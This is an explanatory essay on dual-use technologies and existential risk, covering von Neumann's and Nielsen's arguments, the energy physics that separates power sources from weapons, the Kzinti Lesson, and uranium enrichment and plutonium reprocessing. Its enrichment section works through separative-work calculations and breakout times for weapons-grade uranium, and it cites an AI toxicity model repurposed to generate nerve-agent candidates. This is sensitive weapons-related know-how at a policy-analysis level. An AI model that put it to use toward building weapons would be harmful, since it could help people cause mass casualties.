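# Dual-use technologies: how energy and industry become weapons, and what this means for existential risk

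## What the dual-use argument says

Steel is used to make ploughs and tanks. The ore, the furnace and most of the skill are the same for both, so a country that learns to make good steel cheaply helps its farmers and its army. Steel is therefore a dual-use technology, a term for knowledge, material, equipment or capacity that can serve both peaceful and destructive ends.

"Dual-use" has a narrow and a wide meaning. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, uses the narrow one, which contrasts civil with military purposes. The EA Forum's entry on the subject puts the wide one first, which contrasts benefit with harm, whoever does the harm. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, analysts at the University of Maryland go further and count accidents as well as deliberate misuse. Accidents have to count when the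 question is human survival, because a microbe that escapes from a medical laboratory is as deadly as the same microbe in a weapon.

*Conversion* means the steps by which a civilian technology or plant becomes a weapon or starts making weapons, and *conversion time* runs from the decision to convert to the first usable weapon. A country has *latency* if it could build a weapon soon but has not done so, as when it has steel mills and engine works but no tanks. *Leverage* is the size of an effect relative to the effort or energy that someone puts in. A person with a match in a dry forest has far more leverage than a person with a hammer, because the forest supplies the energy. An *existential risk*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A war that killed a billion people would be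 a catastrophe but might not cause either.

### The argument in five steps

The worry that usefulness and danger grow together dates back at least to the early nuclear age. Set out in order, with AI added at the end, it runs like this:

1. A technology is useful because it lets people change the world more for less effort.
2. The ability to make a change rarely fixes the purpose of the change.
3. So greater ability raises the amount of harm that people can do.
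4. If some people choose harm, or blunder, and defence lags behind, the possible harm can exceed what civilization survives.
5. AI raises ability in many fields at once, and so speeds up everything in the first four steps.

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first three steps their classic form in *Can we survive technology?* (1955), while he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. On his account, the industrial revolution supplied cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, and each of these made the other two more effective. Human reaction times and habits hardly changed, so people used faster machinery mainly to do bigger jobs over a larger area in the same time, rather than to finish the same jobs sooner. The world had room for this expansion from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth. He thought the room was running out by 1955, because weapons could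 act across the whole earth before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

On the second step, von Neumann wrote that technology provides means of control "applicable to any purpose, indifferent to all". One of his examples was climate engineering. A thin layer of coloured matter spread over an ice field would make the ice absorb more sunlight and melt, at a cost he compared to that of building a railway system. The same science would serve climatic warfare equally well. He also doubted that anyone could keep useful and harmful science apart for long. In his experience, attempts to separate secret military science from open science succeeded for perhaps five years.

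He was less successful as a forecaster. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that large-scale intervention in the climate would probably begin in the same period. Neither happened. These errors don't refute the argument, which is about what people become able to do, but they are a reason for caution when someone goes from saying that something could happen to saying that it will.

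The first step is also a little too broad. Smoke alarms and vaccines are useful because they prevent a change, and it is hard to do much damage with either. Since some technologies protect people without adding much destructive power, the third step describes a tendency across technology as a whole, not a rule for every invention.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which requires several things to be true together. One is that some people blunder or want to do harm, and there are historical examples of both. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) but got 15, because a lithium isotope they had assumed was inert became fusion fuel. The fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. As an example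 of intent, Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, whose leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse. According to one historian he cites, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, which shows that people who want to kill on a huge scale and have enough poison to do it may still fail to get it to their victims.

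The argument also depends on defences lagging behind threats. Nielsen thinks they often will, because protection tends to need whole societies to coordinate, and institutions change more slowly than laboratories do. His example of a defence that worked is fire safety. Americans changed building materials, wrote fire codes and paid for alarms and fire brigades, rather than making matches safe. By 2014 they were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, and humanity had already had thousands of years to get used to fire.

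Last, the harm must be able to grow beyond what civilization can absorb. The first three steps don't guarantee this. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is one attempt to support this step. It holds that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

The fifth step concerns Nielsen's main worry, artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that can quickly learn to outperform intelligent people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He expects it to speed up science generally. Threats that once took people decades to discover might then appear ten or a hundred times faster, even if AI systems stayed under human control and did exactly what their users asked. Cures and defences would also arrive faster, so the speed-up is dangerous only if it favours attack, or if people cannot put new defences in place as fast as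 researchers discover them.

### Four kinds of dual-use thing

How a civilian technology becomes a weapon depends on what kind of thing it is. The philosopher John Forge distinguishes research, technologies and artefacts in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2009). The US Bureau of Industry and Security divides its list of export-controlled goods into five groups: equipment, production equipment, materials, software and technology. Separating knowledge, materials, productive capacity and finished devices is enough to trace how civilian technologies become weapons.

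Knowledge converts to weapons use when someone applies it to a new input or goal. Forge takes an example from the British Medical Association, in which a technique for spraying a bacterium that controls gypsy moths would also work for anthrax. That technique would need little further development, but other findings may need years of design, prototypes and testing before they lead to a weapon. Knowledge is also the only kind of dual-use item that nobody can take back once it is public, whereas a customs officer who misses one shipment may still stop the next.

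Materials become weapons when people divert and process them. Ammonium nitrate is a fertilizer also used in improvised bombs, so Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply. The amount of material matters, and inspectors can measure it.

Productive capacity is the machinery, energy supply and trained workforce that produce goods in volume. It can be converted to making weapons by retooling, as car factories were in the Second World War. Workers install new dies and fixtures and learn new inspection standards. This takes longer than misusing a single object, but it yields a steady supply of weapons.

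Finished devices need the least work to become weapons, and sometimes none. Scissors become a weapon when somebody decides to stab with them. Phones, timers and batteries can become parts of a bomb. Forge remarks that scissors are dual-use for an air passenger from the security screen until the exit from baggage claim.

A serious weapon usually requires several of these at once, and the scarcest determines the conversion time. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen relates that after McPhee published the remark in 1974, at least two people worked out plausible designs. Nobody is known to have built one. The amateurs had the knowledge but not the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction.

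### Does understanding always work in both directions?

Von Neumann made the claim about technology, and Nielsen extends it to the underlying science, holding that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". He starts from biology, where researchers who want viruses to carry gene therapies into patients have to learn what governs immune evasion, spread and lethal side effects. These facts are neither good nor bad, and people who can reduce such a property can very often increase it.

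Nielsen's historical example is quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and particles. It led to semiconductors and to much of modern materials science and molecular biology, but it also underpinned nuclear weapons. In the 2025 essay he said outright that the benefits were not available without the harm. By 2026 he said only that it is hard to see how anyone could have had one without the other. The later wording is better, because a world with transistors and no atomic bombs is logically possible, though governments would have had to decide not to build the bombs. They could hardly have kept the physics for one purpose and remained ignorant of it for the other.

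There is good evidence that technology built for a helpful purpose can be turned to harm. *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Evans, 2022) describes a US pharmaceutical company whose researchers had spent years building AI models to predict whether a candidate drug would be toxic. An invitation to a security conference prompted them to ask what would happen if the software looked for toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that were likely to be lethal, including a known nerve agent. The researchers wrote that the possibility had never occurred to them. These were predictions, and someone would still have had to make and deliver the chemicals, but the researchers had quickly turned their knowledge of how to avoid toxic molecules into a way to find them.

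Nuclear weapons do not fit this pattern, as Nielsen concedes in a footnote. A bomb depends on a chain reaction that passes a threshold and runs away, rather than on a dial turned the wrong way. For this example, his best known, he instead argues that fundamental understanding comes before all its applications, and nobody has reason to assume in advance that only good ones will follow. That is plausible, but it makes the claim one of likelihood. It also leaves open whether deeper understanding brings more good than harm, which he says is an empirical question about the universe we live in.

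The claim probably doesn't hold for all knowledge in any sense that matters. Some knowledge, such as the age of a distant star, gives people no control over anything. That could change, as it did for number theory, which had few practical uses for centuries and is now used to protect bank transfers. Other knowledge can be used for good or harm, but the harmful use adds nothing to what people could already do. After the crashes of the De Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, engineers strengthened its pressurized cabin against metal fatigue. In principle they had also learned how to weaken a cabin, but a saboteur in the 1950s already had easier methods.

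The claim is strongest where knowledge gives people control over a system, they can use that control to help or to harm, and the possible harm is worse than anything they could cause before. Virology and toxicology meet all three conditions. For broad theories such as quantum mechanics, it is reasonable to expect the claim to hold. The phrase "deep enough" calls for caution, because a defender of the claim can always dismiss a harmless piece of knowledge as too shallow to count.

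### If almost everything is dual-use

One obvious objection to the label "dual-use" is that it is too broad to be informative, since it fits scissors, fertilizer and quantum mechanics. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises this objection about Norway, where universities continued strict enforcement even after a case ended in acquittal. The article calls the label "increasingly arbitrary" because by some arguments all research qualifies, so officials can treat any of it as dangerous. *The limits of dual use*, on neuroscience, objects that the line between civilian and military has blurred, and argues that regulators should name specific harmful uses instead.

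Lawmakers have dealt with the problem by listing controlled goods. The EUR-Lex summary gives ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and says an unlisted item also needs a licence if the exporter intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Forge would make the definition depend on context. He argues that the category would be "unmanageably large" if every conceivable bad use counted, so an item should qualify only where there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will put it into an improvised one. The same item could therefore be dual-use in one country and decade but not in another.

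A test based on known threats works for fertilizer but less well for new science, because it misses threats nobody has thought of, as in the case of the drug researchers. Evans reaches the opposite conclusion to Forge, that we should treat all research as dual-use and spread attention more widely instead of focusing mostly on a short list of familiar dangers.

Both positions become easier to hold if we ask how dual-use a technology is, rather than whether it is dual-use at all. The answer depends mostly on how much harm the technology makes possible, how costly and slow conversion is, how many actors could carry it out, and whether defence keeps up. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) used very similar criteria for the US Department of Defense: how easy the technology is to use, how well it would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker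 would need, and how far defenders could prevent or limit the damage. Every capability the committee examined was dual-use, but its levels of concern ranged from high to minimal. Re-creating known viruses ranked near the top because many actors already had access to the means. Creating new pathogens ranked low because the design problems were severe. Gene drives in humans, which spread a trait through a population over generations, ranked last because an attacker would have to wait for the victims' descendants. The committee called its ranking a snapshot, and several of the barriers it listed were gaps in knowledge, which research tends to close.

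A rough comparison of four items from the discussion above shows how far apart the answers can be.

| Item | Possible harm | Conversion | Who could do it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | One or a few people | None needed | Almost anyone | Screening where it matters |
| Ammonium nitrate | A building or a street | Quick and cheap | Small groups | Control of supply |
| Known virus, re-created | An epidemic | Needs laboratory skill | Many actors, by the National Academies' 2018 assessment | Depends on surveillance and vaccines |
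| Fissile material | A city per weapon | Slow and costly to obtain | States only, in Forge's judgement | Weak after launch, stronger before |

The columns interact. A weapon that could destroy a city poses a different problem when nine thousand groups can build it than when only nine governments can. In Nielsen's view, several columns changed together over the last century. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous slaughter but could not threaten the species. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He argues that in 2026 smaller actors can plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

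## Energy sources: what separates a power supply from a weapon

Von Neumann lists cheaper energy first among the things the industrial revolution supplied, so energy is a fair place to test whether usefulness and danger grow together. A large power station generates about one gigawatt of electricity. At that rate, it produces the energy of a one-kiloton explosion in about 70 minutes and more than the energy of the Hiroshima bomb in a day. The world runs the equivalent of a few thousand such stations, and people do not consider them weapons.

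*Energy* is the capacity to move or heat things, measured in joules. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,200 joules. *Power* is the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second, so a gigawatt is a billion joules per second. *Energy density* is the energy stored per kilogram or per litre, and fuels can rank differently depending on which is used. Liquid hydrogen holds about 2.6 times as much energy as petrol per kilogram but only about a quarter as much per litre.

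A kiloton is 4.184 trillion joules, which a one-gigawatt power station generates as electricity in just under 70 minutes. Stations that run on coal, gas or uranium turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so the furnace or reactor releases a kiloton of heat roughly every 23 minutes.

### What a weapon needs

To work as a weapon, an energy source has to supply enough energy, release it fast, deliver it to a target and leave the user unharmed. A power station supplies more than enough energy, but it releases that energy steadily, cannot move, and can deliver electricity only to customers connected to its wires.

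The energy needed to do harm depends on the target, and it can be tiny. A ten-gram bullet travelling at the speed of sound carries a little under 600 joules. A single chocolate chip contains about 3 food Calories, or 12,500 joules, roughly the energy of twenty such bullets. The bullet kills because it puts its energy into a small part of a fragile body. Destroying a city takes kilotons, but even that much energy is easy to find. About 93 tonnes of petrol contain a kiloton of energy, and three or four road tankers can carry that much petrol.

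Releasing energy quickly is harder. The physicist Richard Muller's textbook chapter *Energy and Power* (2008) explains that in most explosions, a lot of stored energy suddenly turns into heat in a confined space. The heat turns matter into gas at enormous pressure, and the gas expands and throws out debris, which does the damage. Chocolate chip cookies contain about eight times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, but the body takes hours to digest and burn a cookie. A gram of TNT releases its 2,700 joules in about a millionth of a second, which is a power of 2.7 gigawatts, more than the output of two large power stations.

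TNT can react this quickly because it already contains everything the reaction needs, whereas petrol needs oxygen from the air. The lecture note *Energy Density* puts petrol at about 45 megajoules (million joules) per kilogram. That is more than ten times the 4.184 megajoules per kilogram used for TNT in the definition of the kiloton, and more than sixteen times the 2.7 megajoules that Muller gives for real TNT. But a kilogram of petrol needs about 15 kilograms of air to burn completely. With the air included, the mixture holds about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, almost the same as real TNT. The mixture for one kilogram of petrol also fills about 12 cubic metres, while TNT with the same energy would fit in a bucket.

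Liquid petrol burns only where its vapour meets air, so a burning tank usually produces a fire rather than a blast. A full car tank holds about 45 kilograms of petrol, with the energy of nearly half a tonne of TNT, yet cars rarely explode when they crash. Muller points out that cars explode in films because the crew has loaded them with explosives. Armies have built fuel-air weapons, which make fuel explosive by scattering it through the air before igniting it. A petrol bomb doesn't need a blast because it works by setting things alight, and petrol burns quickly enough for that.

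Delivery means getting the energy to a target. A reservoir holding a cubic kilometre of water releases about as much energy as 230 kilotons of TNT if the water drops by an average of 100 metres, and a broken dam could release most of that within hours. But water runs only downhill, usually towards the owner's own towns, so a dam is more useful to an enemy as a target than to its owner as a weapon.

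A weapon must be safe to store and transport, as well as to use. TNT is practical partly because it tolerates rough handling until a detonator sets it off. An attacker willing to die can ignore part of this requirement, which is one reason suicide attacks are hard to prevent. Even governments cannot always meet the requirement. The Castle Bravo nuclear test released more than enough energy, and released it fast enough, but its fallout irradiated people its designers did not intend to harm.

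When a weapon has to travel, its energy density determines how much the attacker must carry. The table shows how much of each source holds one kiloton of energy. The battery figures come from Galactic Library's *Energy Storage*, which describes commercial lithium-ion cells as of 2021, and the meteor and uranium figures come from Muller.

| Source | Energy per kilogram | Amount holding one kiloton | How fast the energy comes out |
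|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries | 0.33 to 1 megajoule | 4,200 to 12,600 tonnes | About 20 to 50 minutes |
| TNT, by convention | 4.184 megajoules | 1,000 tonnes | A millionth of a second for one gram |
| Any object at 2.9 km/s | 4.2 megajoules | 1,000 tonnes | On impact |
| Petrol | 45 megajoules | 93 tonnes, plus about 1,400 tonnes of air | Minutes to hours in a fire |
| Meteor at 30 km/s | 450 megajoules | 9 tonnes | On impact |
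| Uranium-235 | 82 million megajoules | 51 grams, if every atom splits | About a microsecond in a bomb, years in a reactor |

The third row holds for any material, because kinetic energy (½ × mass × speed²) depends only on mass and speed. A kilogram moving at 2,900 metres per second carries about 4.2 million joules, the energy of a kilogram of TNT. (Muller gets 2.3 kilometres per second because he compares the moving object with real TNT.) Because energy rises with the square of speed, a satellite in low orbit, moving at nearly 8 kilometres per second, carries about seven times the energy of its weight in TNT. Muller describes American plans to destroy nuclear warheads by putting a guided lump of heavy material in their path. He calculates that at a closing speed of 7 kilometres per second, making the lump out of explosive would add very little. An asteroid of plain rock explodes when it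 hits the ground for the same reason.

### The world's energy and the world's arsenals

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, equivalent to about 143,000 megatons of TNT, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) estimates that militaries had 9,745 usable nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, with a combined yield of about 2,033 megatons. Russia and the United States held about four-fifths of that yield. The world therefore uses as much energy in about five days as all these warheads would release.

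The larger quantity, the world's annual energy use, is harmless because people spread its use over the whole planet and the whole year. 600 exajoules a year is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts), or 4.5 kilotons every second. Shared among more than eight billion people, that is about 2.3 kilowatts each, roughly the power of an electric kettle. The energy flows through engines, boilers and motors, and about two-thirds of it ends up as waste heat. The average usable warhead has a yield of just over 200 kilotons and releases it over a single target within about a millionth of a second. For that instant, its power is tens of millions of times that of the world economy.

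"Harmless" here means only that the energy does not explode. Fossil fuels supplied 86 per cent of the 2025 total, and the Energy Institute puts the energy sector's carbon dioxide emissions that year at almost 36 billion tonnes. The resulting climate change does serious harm, but that harm comes from a by-product of burning fuel, and getting the same amount of energy from sunlight would not cause it.

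Total yield is also a crude measure of what an arsenal can do, because the damage depends on how an attacker divides and aims the energy as well as on how much there is. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so ten 100-kiloton warheads devastate about twice the area of a single one-megaton warhead with the same total energy.

### What a kiloton costs

Energy is not the scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon, so cheaper power alone would not bring the bomb within reach of many more people. Nielsen (2023) shows this in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* by calculating what a kiloton of explosive energy would cost if someone could produce it directly from electricity without loss. A kiloton is about 1.16 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $58,000 at a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nielsen gives an order-of-magnitude figure of about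 $50,000.

He then uses a Brookings study's cost estimate for the B83, an American thermonuclear bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons. Each bomb cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including research, development and testing but not operations and later upkeep. In 2023 dollars that is about $8,000 per kiloton, or about a sixth of the cost of the same amount of energy as electricity.

This is possible because the energy is already in the atomic nuclei of the fuel, so the bomb's makers do not have to supply it. They pay to obtain the fuel and to build a device that releases the energy.

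The comparison uses electricity, which is an expensive form of energy. At Muller's 2008 prices, heat from coal cost about one twenty-fifth as much as household electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or less than $5,000 per kiloton. The B83 would not have been cheaper than that. Measuring cost per kiloton also favors large bombs. If a bomb with the Hiroshima bomb's yield, about 15 kilotons, cost as much to make as a B83, each kiloton would cost more than $600,000.

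The B83 also came from an industry that already existed. A country starting from nothing faces costs more like those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Nielsen puts the project's cost at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Its three bombs exploded in 1945 and released about 60 kilotons in total, which works out to more than $300 million per kiloton. The same amount of energy as electricity would have cost about $3.5 million, less than a five-thousandth of the project's cost.

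The main bottleneck in making nuclear weapons is fissile material, not energy. The amateur bomb designers of the 1970s lacked this material too. If von Neumann had been right that energy would soon be almost free, some steps in making fissile material would have become cheaper, but a bomb maker would still have needed a plant to make it in.

### The Kzinti Lesson

In space travel, a power source can come much closer to being a ready-made weapon. The best-known version of this idea is Larry Niven's science fiction story *The Warriors* (1966), in which a ship of peaceful colonists meets a warship of the kzinti, a catlike alien species. A kzinti telepath reads the colonists' minds and reports that they have no weapons, which the colonists themselves believe, and that their engine is "pitifully weak". The engine propels the ship by shining an immense beam of light backwards. When the kzinti start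 to roast the crew alive, one of the colonists turns the ship round and slices the warship in two with the beam.

Niven stated the moral in his novel *Ringworld* (1970): a reaction drive is as good a weapon as it is a drive. Readers call this the Kzinti Lesson. A reaction drive is any engine that moves a vehicle forward by throwing something backward, as every rocket does.

The physics behind it takes only a few lines. Thrust, the force that pushes the ship, equals the mass of exhaust leaving each second multiplied by the exhaust velocity. The kinetic energy leaving each second is half that mass multiplied by the velocity squared. Combining the two gives:

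exhaust power = ½ × thrust × exhaust velocity

An engine that burns hydrogen with oxygen expels its exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres per second. At a thrust of 1,000 kilonewtons, enough to hold up about 100 tonnes against the earth's gravity, the exhaust carries 2.2 gigawatts. A future fusion engine with the same thrust and an exhaust velocity of 1,000 kilometres per second would expel 500 gigawatts, equivalent to a kiloton of TNT every eight seconds.

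Engineers would want the second engine because it uses one kilogram of propellant a second instead of 227. In the maxim, "efficiency" means this lower propellant use, which requires 227 times as much power in the exhaust.

Light is the extreme case, since nothing moves faster. A drive that uses light as its exhaust needs 300 megawatts for every newton of thrust, according to the blog post *Fight Or Flight* (2015). (The formula for light has no ½, because a beam's energy equals its momentum times the speed of light.) Niven's colonists can accelerate at only a twentieth of the earth's gravity, so the telepath was right that their ship could not run away. But if the ship weighed 1,000 tonnes, even that acceleration would take a beam of about 150 terawatts, nearly eight times the power of the whole world's energy supply.

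The maxim is wrong if it refers only to efficiency, because a drive must combine high exhaust velocity with high thrust to be dangerous. Ion engines, which already fly on many spacecraft, use electricity to expel small amounts of gas at very high speed. With an exhaust velocity of 45 kilometres per second and a thrust of a tenth of a newton, such an engine puts about 2,250 watts into its exhaust. It uses propellant ten times as efficiently as the hydrogen engine, but its exhaust has only about the power of an electric kettle and poses little danger.

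A bigger problem is that exhaust spreads out. On a forum for players of the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, the user magnemoe argued that Niven was wrong because the flame disperses quickly and any artillery would outrange it. A rough calculation supports this objection. If the 500-gigawatt exhaust spreads in a cone of ten degrees on either side of its axis, it delivers about 5 megawatts per square metre at one kilometre, roughly 5,000 times the strength of full sunlight at ground level. At 100 kilometres, that falls to about 500 watts per square metre, half the strength of sunlight. Spacecraft could easily fight at greater distances than that.

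A cone that wide reduces the engine's thrust by less than one per cent, so an engineer who only wanted to move a ship would have little reason to narrow it. But a weapon depends almost entirely on a narrow beam, so a good drive is not automatically a good weapon, even if it has power to spare. Niven seems to have seen this difficulty. One of his kzinti dismisses the light drive because its beam must be very wide, then realizes too late that it might be a laser. The colonists in the story also have a reason to use a narrow beam, because they send messages back to the solar system with the drive.

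In reply to magnemoe, Mad Rocket Scientist (2018) conceded the point about the exhaust but argued that the danger is the ship itself, which could ram its target. Any setting with cheap, fast drives would also have cheap, fast missiles. A solid object does not spread out as it travels, and Baird (2013) explains in *What is the range of weapons if used in space?* that space has so little friction that a projectile's range is effectively infinite.

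The maxim holds up much better on this version. A rocket that starts with half its weight in propellant and burns all of it reaches about 0.69 times its exhaust velocity. With the hydrogen engine, that is about 3 kilometres per second, which gives the ship kinetic energy equal to roughly its own weight in TNT. With the fusion engine, it is about 690 kilometres per second, and the energy equals some 57,000 times the ship's weight in TNT, or 57 megatons if 1,000 tonnes of ship are left at the end. The exhaust's power rises in proportion to its velocity, but the ship's energy rises with the square of that velocity, so a better drive makes the ship more destructive as a projectile faster than it makes the exhaust more destructive.

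Rockets have done more harm by delivering weapons than through their exhaust. The Soviet R-7, which put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, began as a missile for carrying a nuclear warhead between continents, while its exhaust was dangerous only to people near the launch pad.

Ramming a target also takes less fuel than stopping at it. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* quotes a 2025 essay from Beren's Blog noting that an invasion ship must carry enough fuel to slow down at its destination. For the fusion ship above, stopping would raise the propellant needed at departure from one tonne to three for every tonne delivered. A passenger ship could therefore be used as a weapon without modification, by skipping its braking burn.

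Defenders would have some advantages. The same essay argues that a braking ship points its exhaust at its target, which reveals its approach, though a ship intended to crash would not need to brake. Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars* adds that telescopes could spot manoeuvring spacecraft from very far away, and that people on a planet can dig in and use the oceans to absorb heat. Branwen still thinks attackers would probably win a war between star systems, but he also says that the power needed to destroy a planet by impact is beyond any design known to be feasible. No one is close to building the 500-gigawatt engine either, so for now the Kzinti Lesson is a warning about the risks that fast space travel would bring.

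### Sources that make poor weapons

Solar panels and wind turbines would make poor weapons because they collect energy slowly over a large area and don't store it. Full sunlight delivers about one kilowatt per square metre, and a panel that converts a fifth of it yields 200 watts. Producing a gigawatt at midday therefore takes five square kilometres of panels, which would need 70 minutes to collect as much energy as a kiloton of TNT releases. Someone who broke into a solar farm would find no stored energy to release, and the panels would stop producing power at sunset.

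Wind is even more spread out. Muller describes a plan for 170 turbines off the coast of Massachusetts, in a square five miles on each side. They had to be half a mile apart because each turbine slows the wind and makes it turbulent for those behind it. At full output the farm would have delivered 0.42 gigawatts, so it would have needed nearly three hours of strong wind to produce a kiloton of energy.

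Batteries add storage, but lithium-ion cells hold at most a quarter as much energy as the same weight of TNT, by the convention used to define a kiloton, and they take many minutes to discharge. A battery can catch fire, but as a bomb it would be heavier than ordinary explosives for the same energy, and far slower.

These sources are growing quickly. The Energy Institute reports that solar generation rose by about 30 per cent in 2025 and reached 8.7 per cent of the world's electricity, just ahead of wind at 8.4 per cent. Renewables added more to total energy supply that year than any other source. Much of the new energy therefore comes from equipment that would be nearly useless as a weapon, which is evidence against a simple rule that more energy means more destructive power. However, electricity from a solar farm can run a shell factory or a uranium enrichment plant as well as electricity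 from any other source.

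## Nuclear fuel: how a reactor programme can supply weapons material

Nuclear power is closer to weapons production than any other way of generating electricity, because reactors and bombs both depend on fissile material. A country with a reactor programme may be able to get material for a bomb by enriching uranium further than its reactors require or by extracting plutonium from used fuel.

### Enriching uranium

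Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the rest is almost all uranium-238. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235. Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, puts typical reactor fuel at 3 to 5 per cent and calls anything under 20 per cent low-enriched. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants have to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than one per cent. Most plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so operators connect thousands of them. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium.

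Engineers measure the effort in *separative work units* (SWU). A plant takes in F kilograms of feed and turns out P kilograms of enriched product and T kilograms of waste, or tails. No uranium disappears on the way, so F = P + T, and the uranium-235 in the feed equals the uranium-235 in the product and tails together. In the standard formula, which appears in Energy Education's *Separative work unit*, a mixture with a share x of uranium-235 has the value:

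V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets closer to either pure isotope. The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in:

SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent from natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. It needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kilograms of feed, of which 217.25 kilograms end up as tails. The value function V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is therefore 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

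Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Of every thousand atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If we ignore the uranium-235 lost in the tails, getting to 5 per cent uranium-235 means removing about 860 of the 993. Getting from 5 to 20 per cent means removing another 105, from 20 to 60 per cent another 23, and from 60 to 90 per cent only four more.

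The table shows how this affects conversion time. The last column assumes a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. It follows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, in counting 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb.

| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work already done | Share of the 193 SWU | Time to enrich enough for one bomb |
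|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% | 13 months |
| 5% | 19 kg | 137 SWU | 71% | 16 weeks |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98% | 9 days |

A country with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has already done more than two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. The time needed for the remaining enrichment doesn't include rearranging the plant, which may be necessary first, or turning the uranium into a working weapon, which could take months or years. But inspectors can observe enrichment better than the other stages, so a shorter enrichment time also means less warning.

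Civilian enrichment plants are also much larger than a small bomb programme needs. A one-gigawatt reactor takes about 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year. Enriching that fuel to 5 per cent takes about 144,000 SWU, which is enough to produce weapons-grade uranium for more than 25 bombs.

The energy needed is again too small to be an obstacle. A modern centrifuge plant uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 270,000 kilowatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt power station generates in 16 minutes. Low consumption also makes a small plant easier to hide, because it gives off little heat and needs no large power line.

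### Plutonium from spent fuel

Plutonium barely occurs in nature, but every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes it. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and soon decays into plutonium-239, which is fissile. After several years in a power reactor, fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, and a one-gigawatt reactor produces about 200 kilograms a year. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb.

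Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, a plant can separate them chemically, a process called reprocessing. This is difficult because spent fuel fresh from the reactor would give anyone standing beside it without shielding a fatal dose of radiation within minutes. Workers therefore have to operate the plant by remote control from behind thick concrete. France and a few other countries reprocess commercial fuel to reuse the plutonium. Once the plutonium is separated, the spent fuel's radiation no longer protects it from theft or diversion.

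The quality of the plutonium depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. A short stay produces mostly plutonium-239, which bomb designers prefer. A longer stay adds heavier isotopes that make a weapon harder to build, though not impossible. The US government has disclosed that in 1962 it successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium.

### From international ownership to inspection

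In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American secretary of state formed a committee under Dean Acheson to address the problem. The committee appointed a board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, a public power administrator. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, started from the fact that peaceful and military nuclear work are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

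The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need 300 inspectors, and these inspectors would have had to question staff as well as check instruments. They could not have searched intelligently for a factory that used a principle unknown to them. Good scientists would not have wanted a policing job. And as long as each country owned plants that it could convert to weapons use, fear of its neighbours would give it a reason to cheat.

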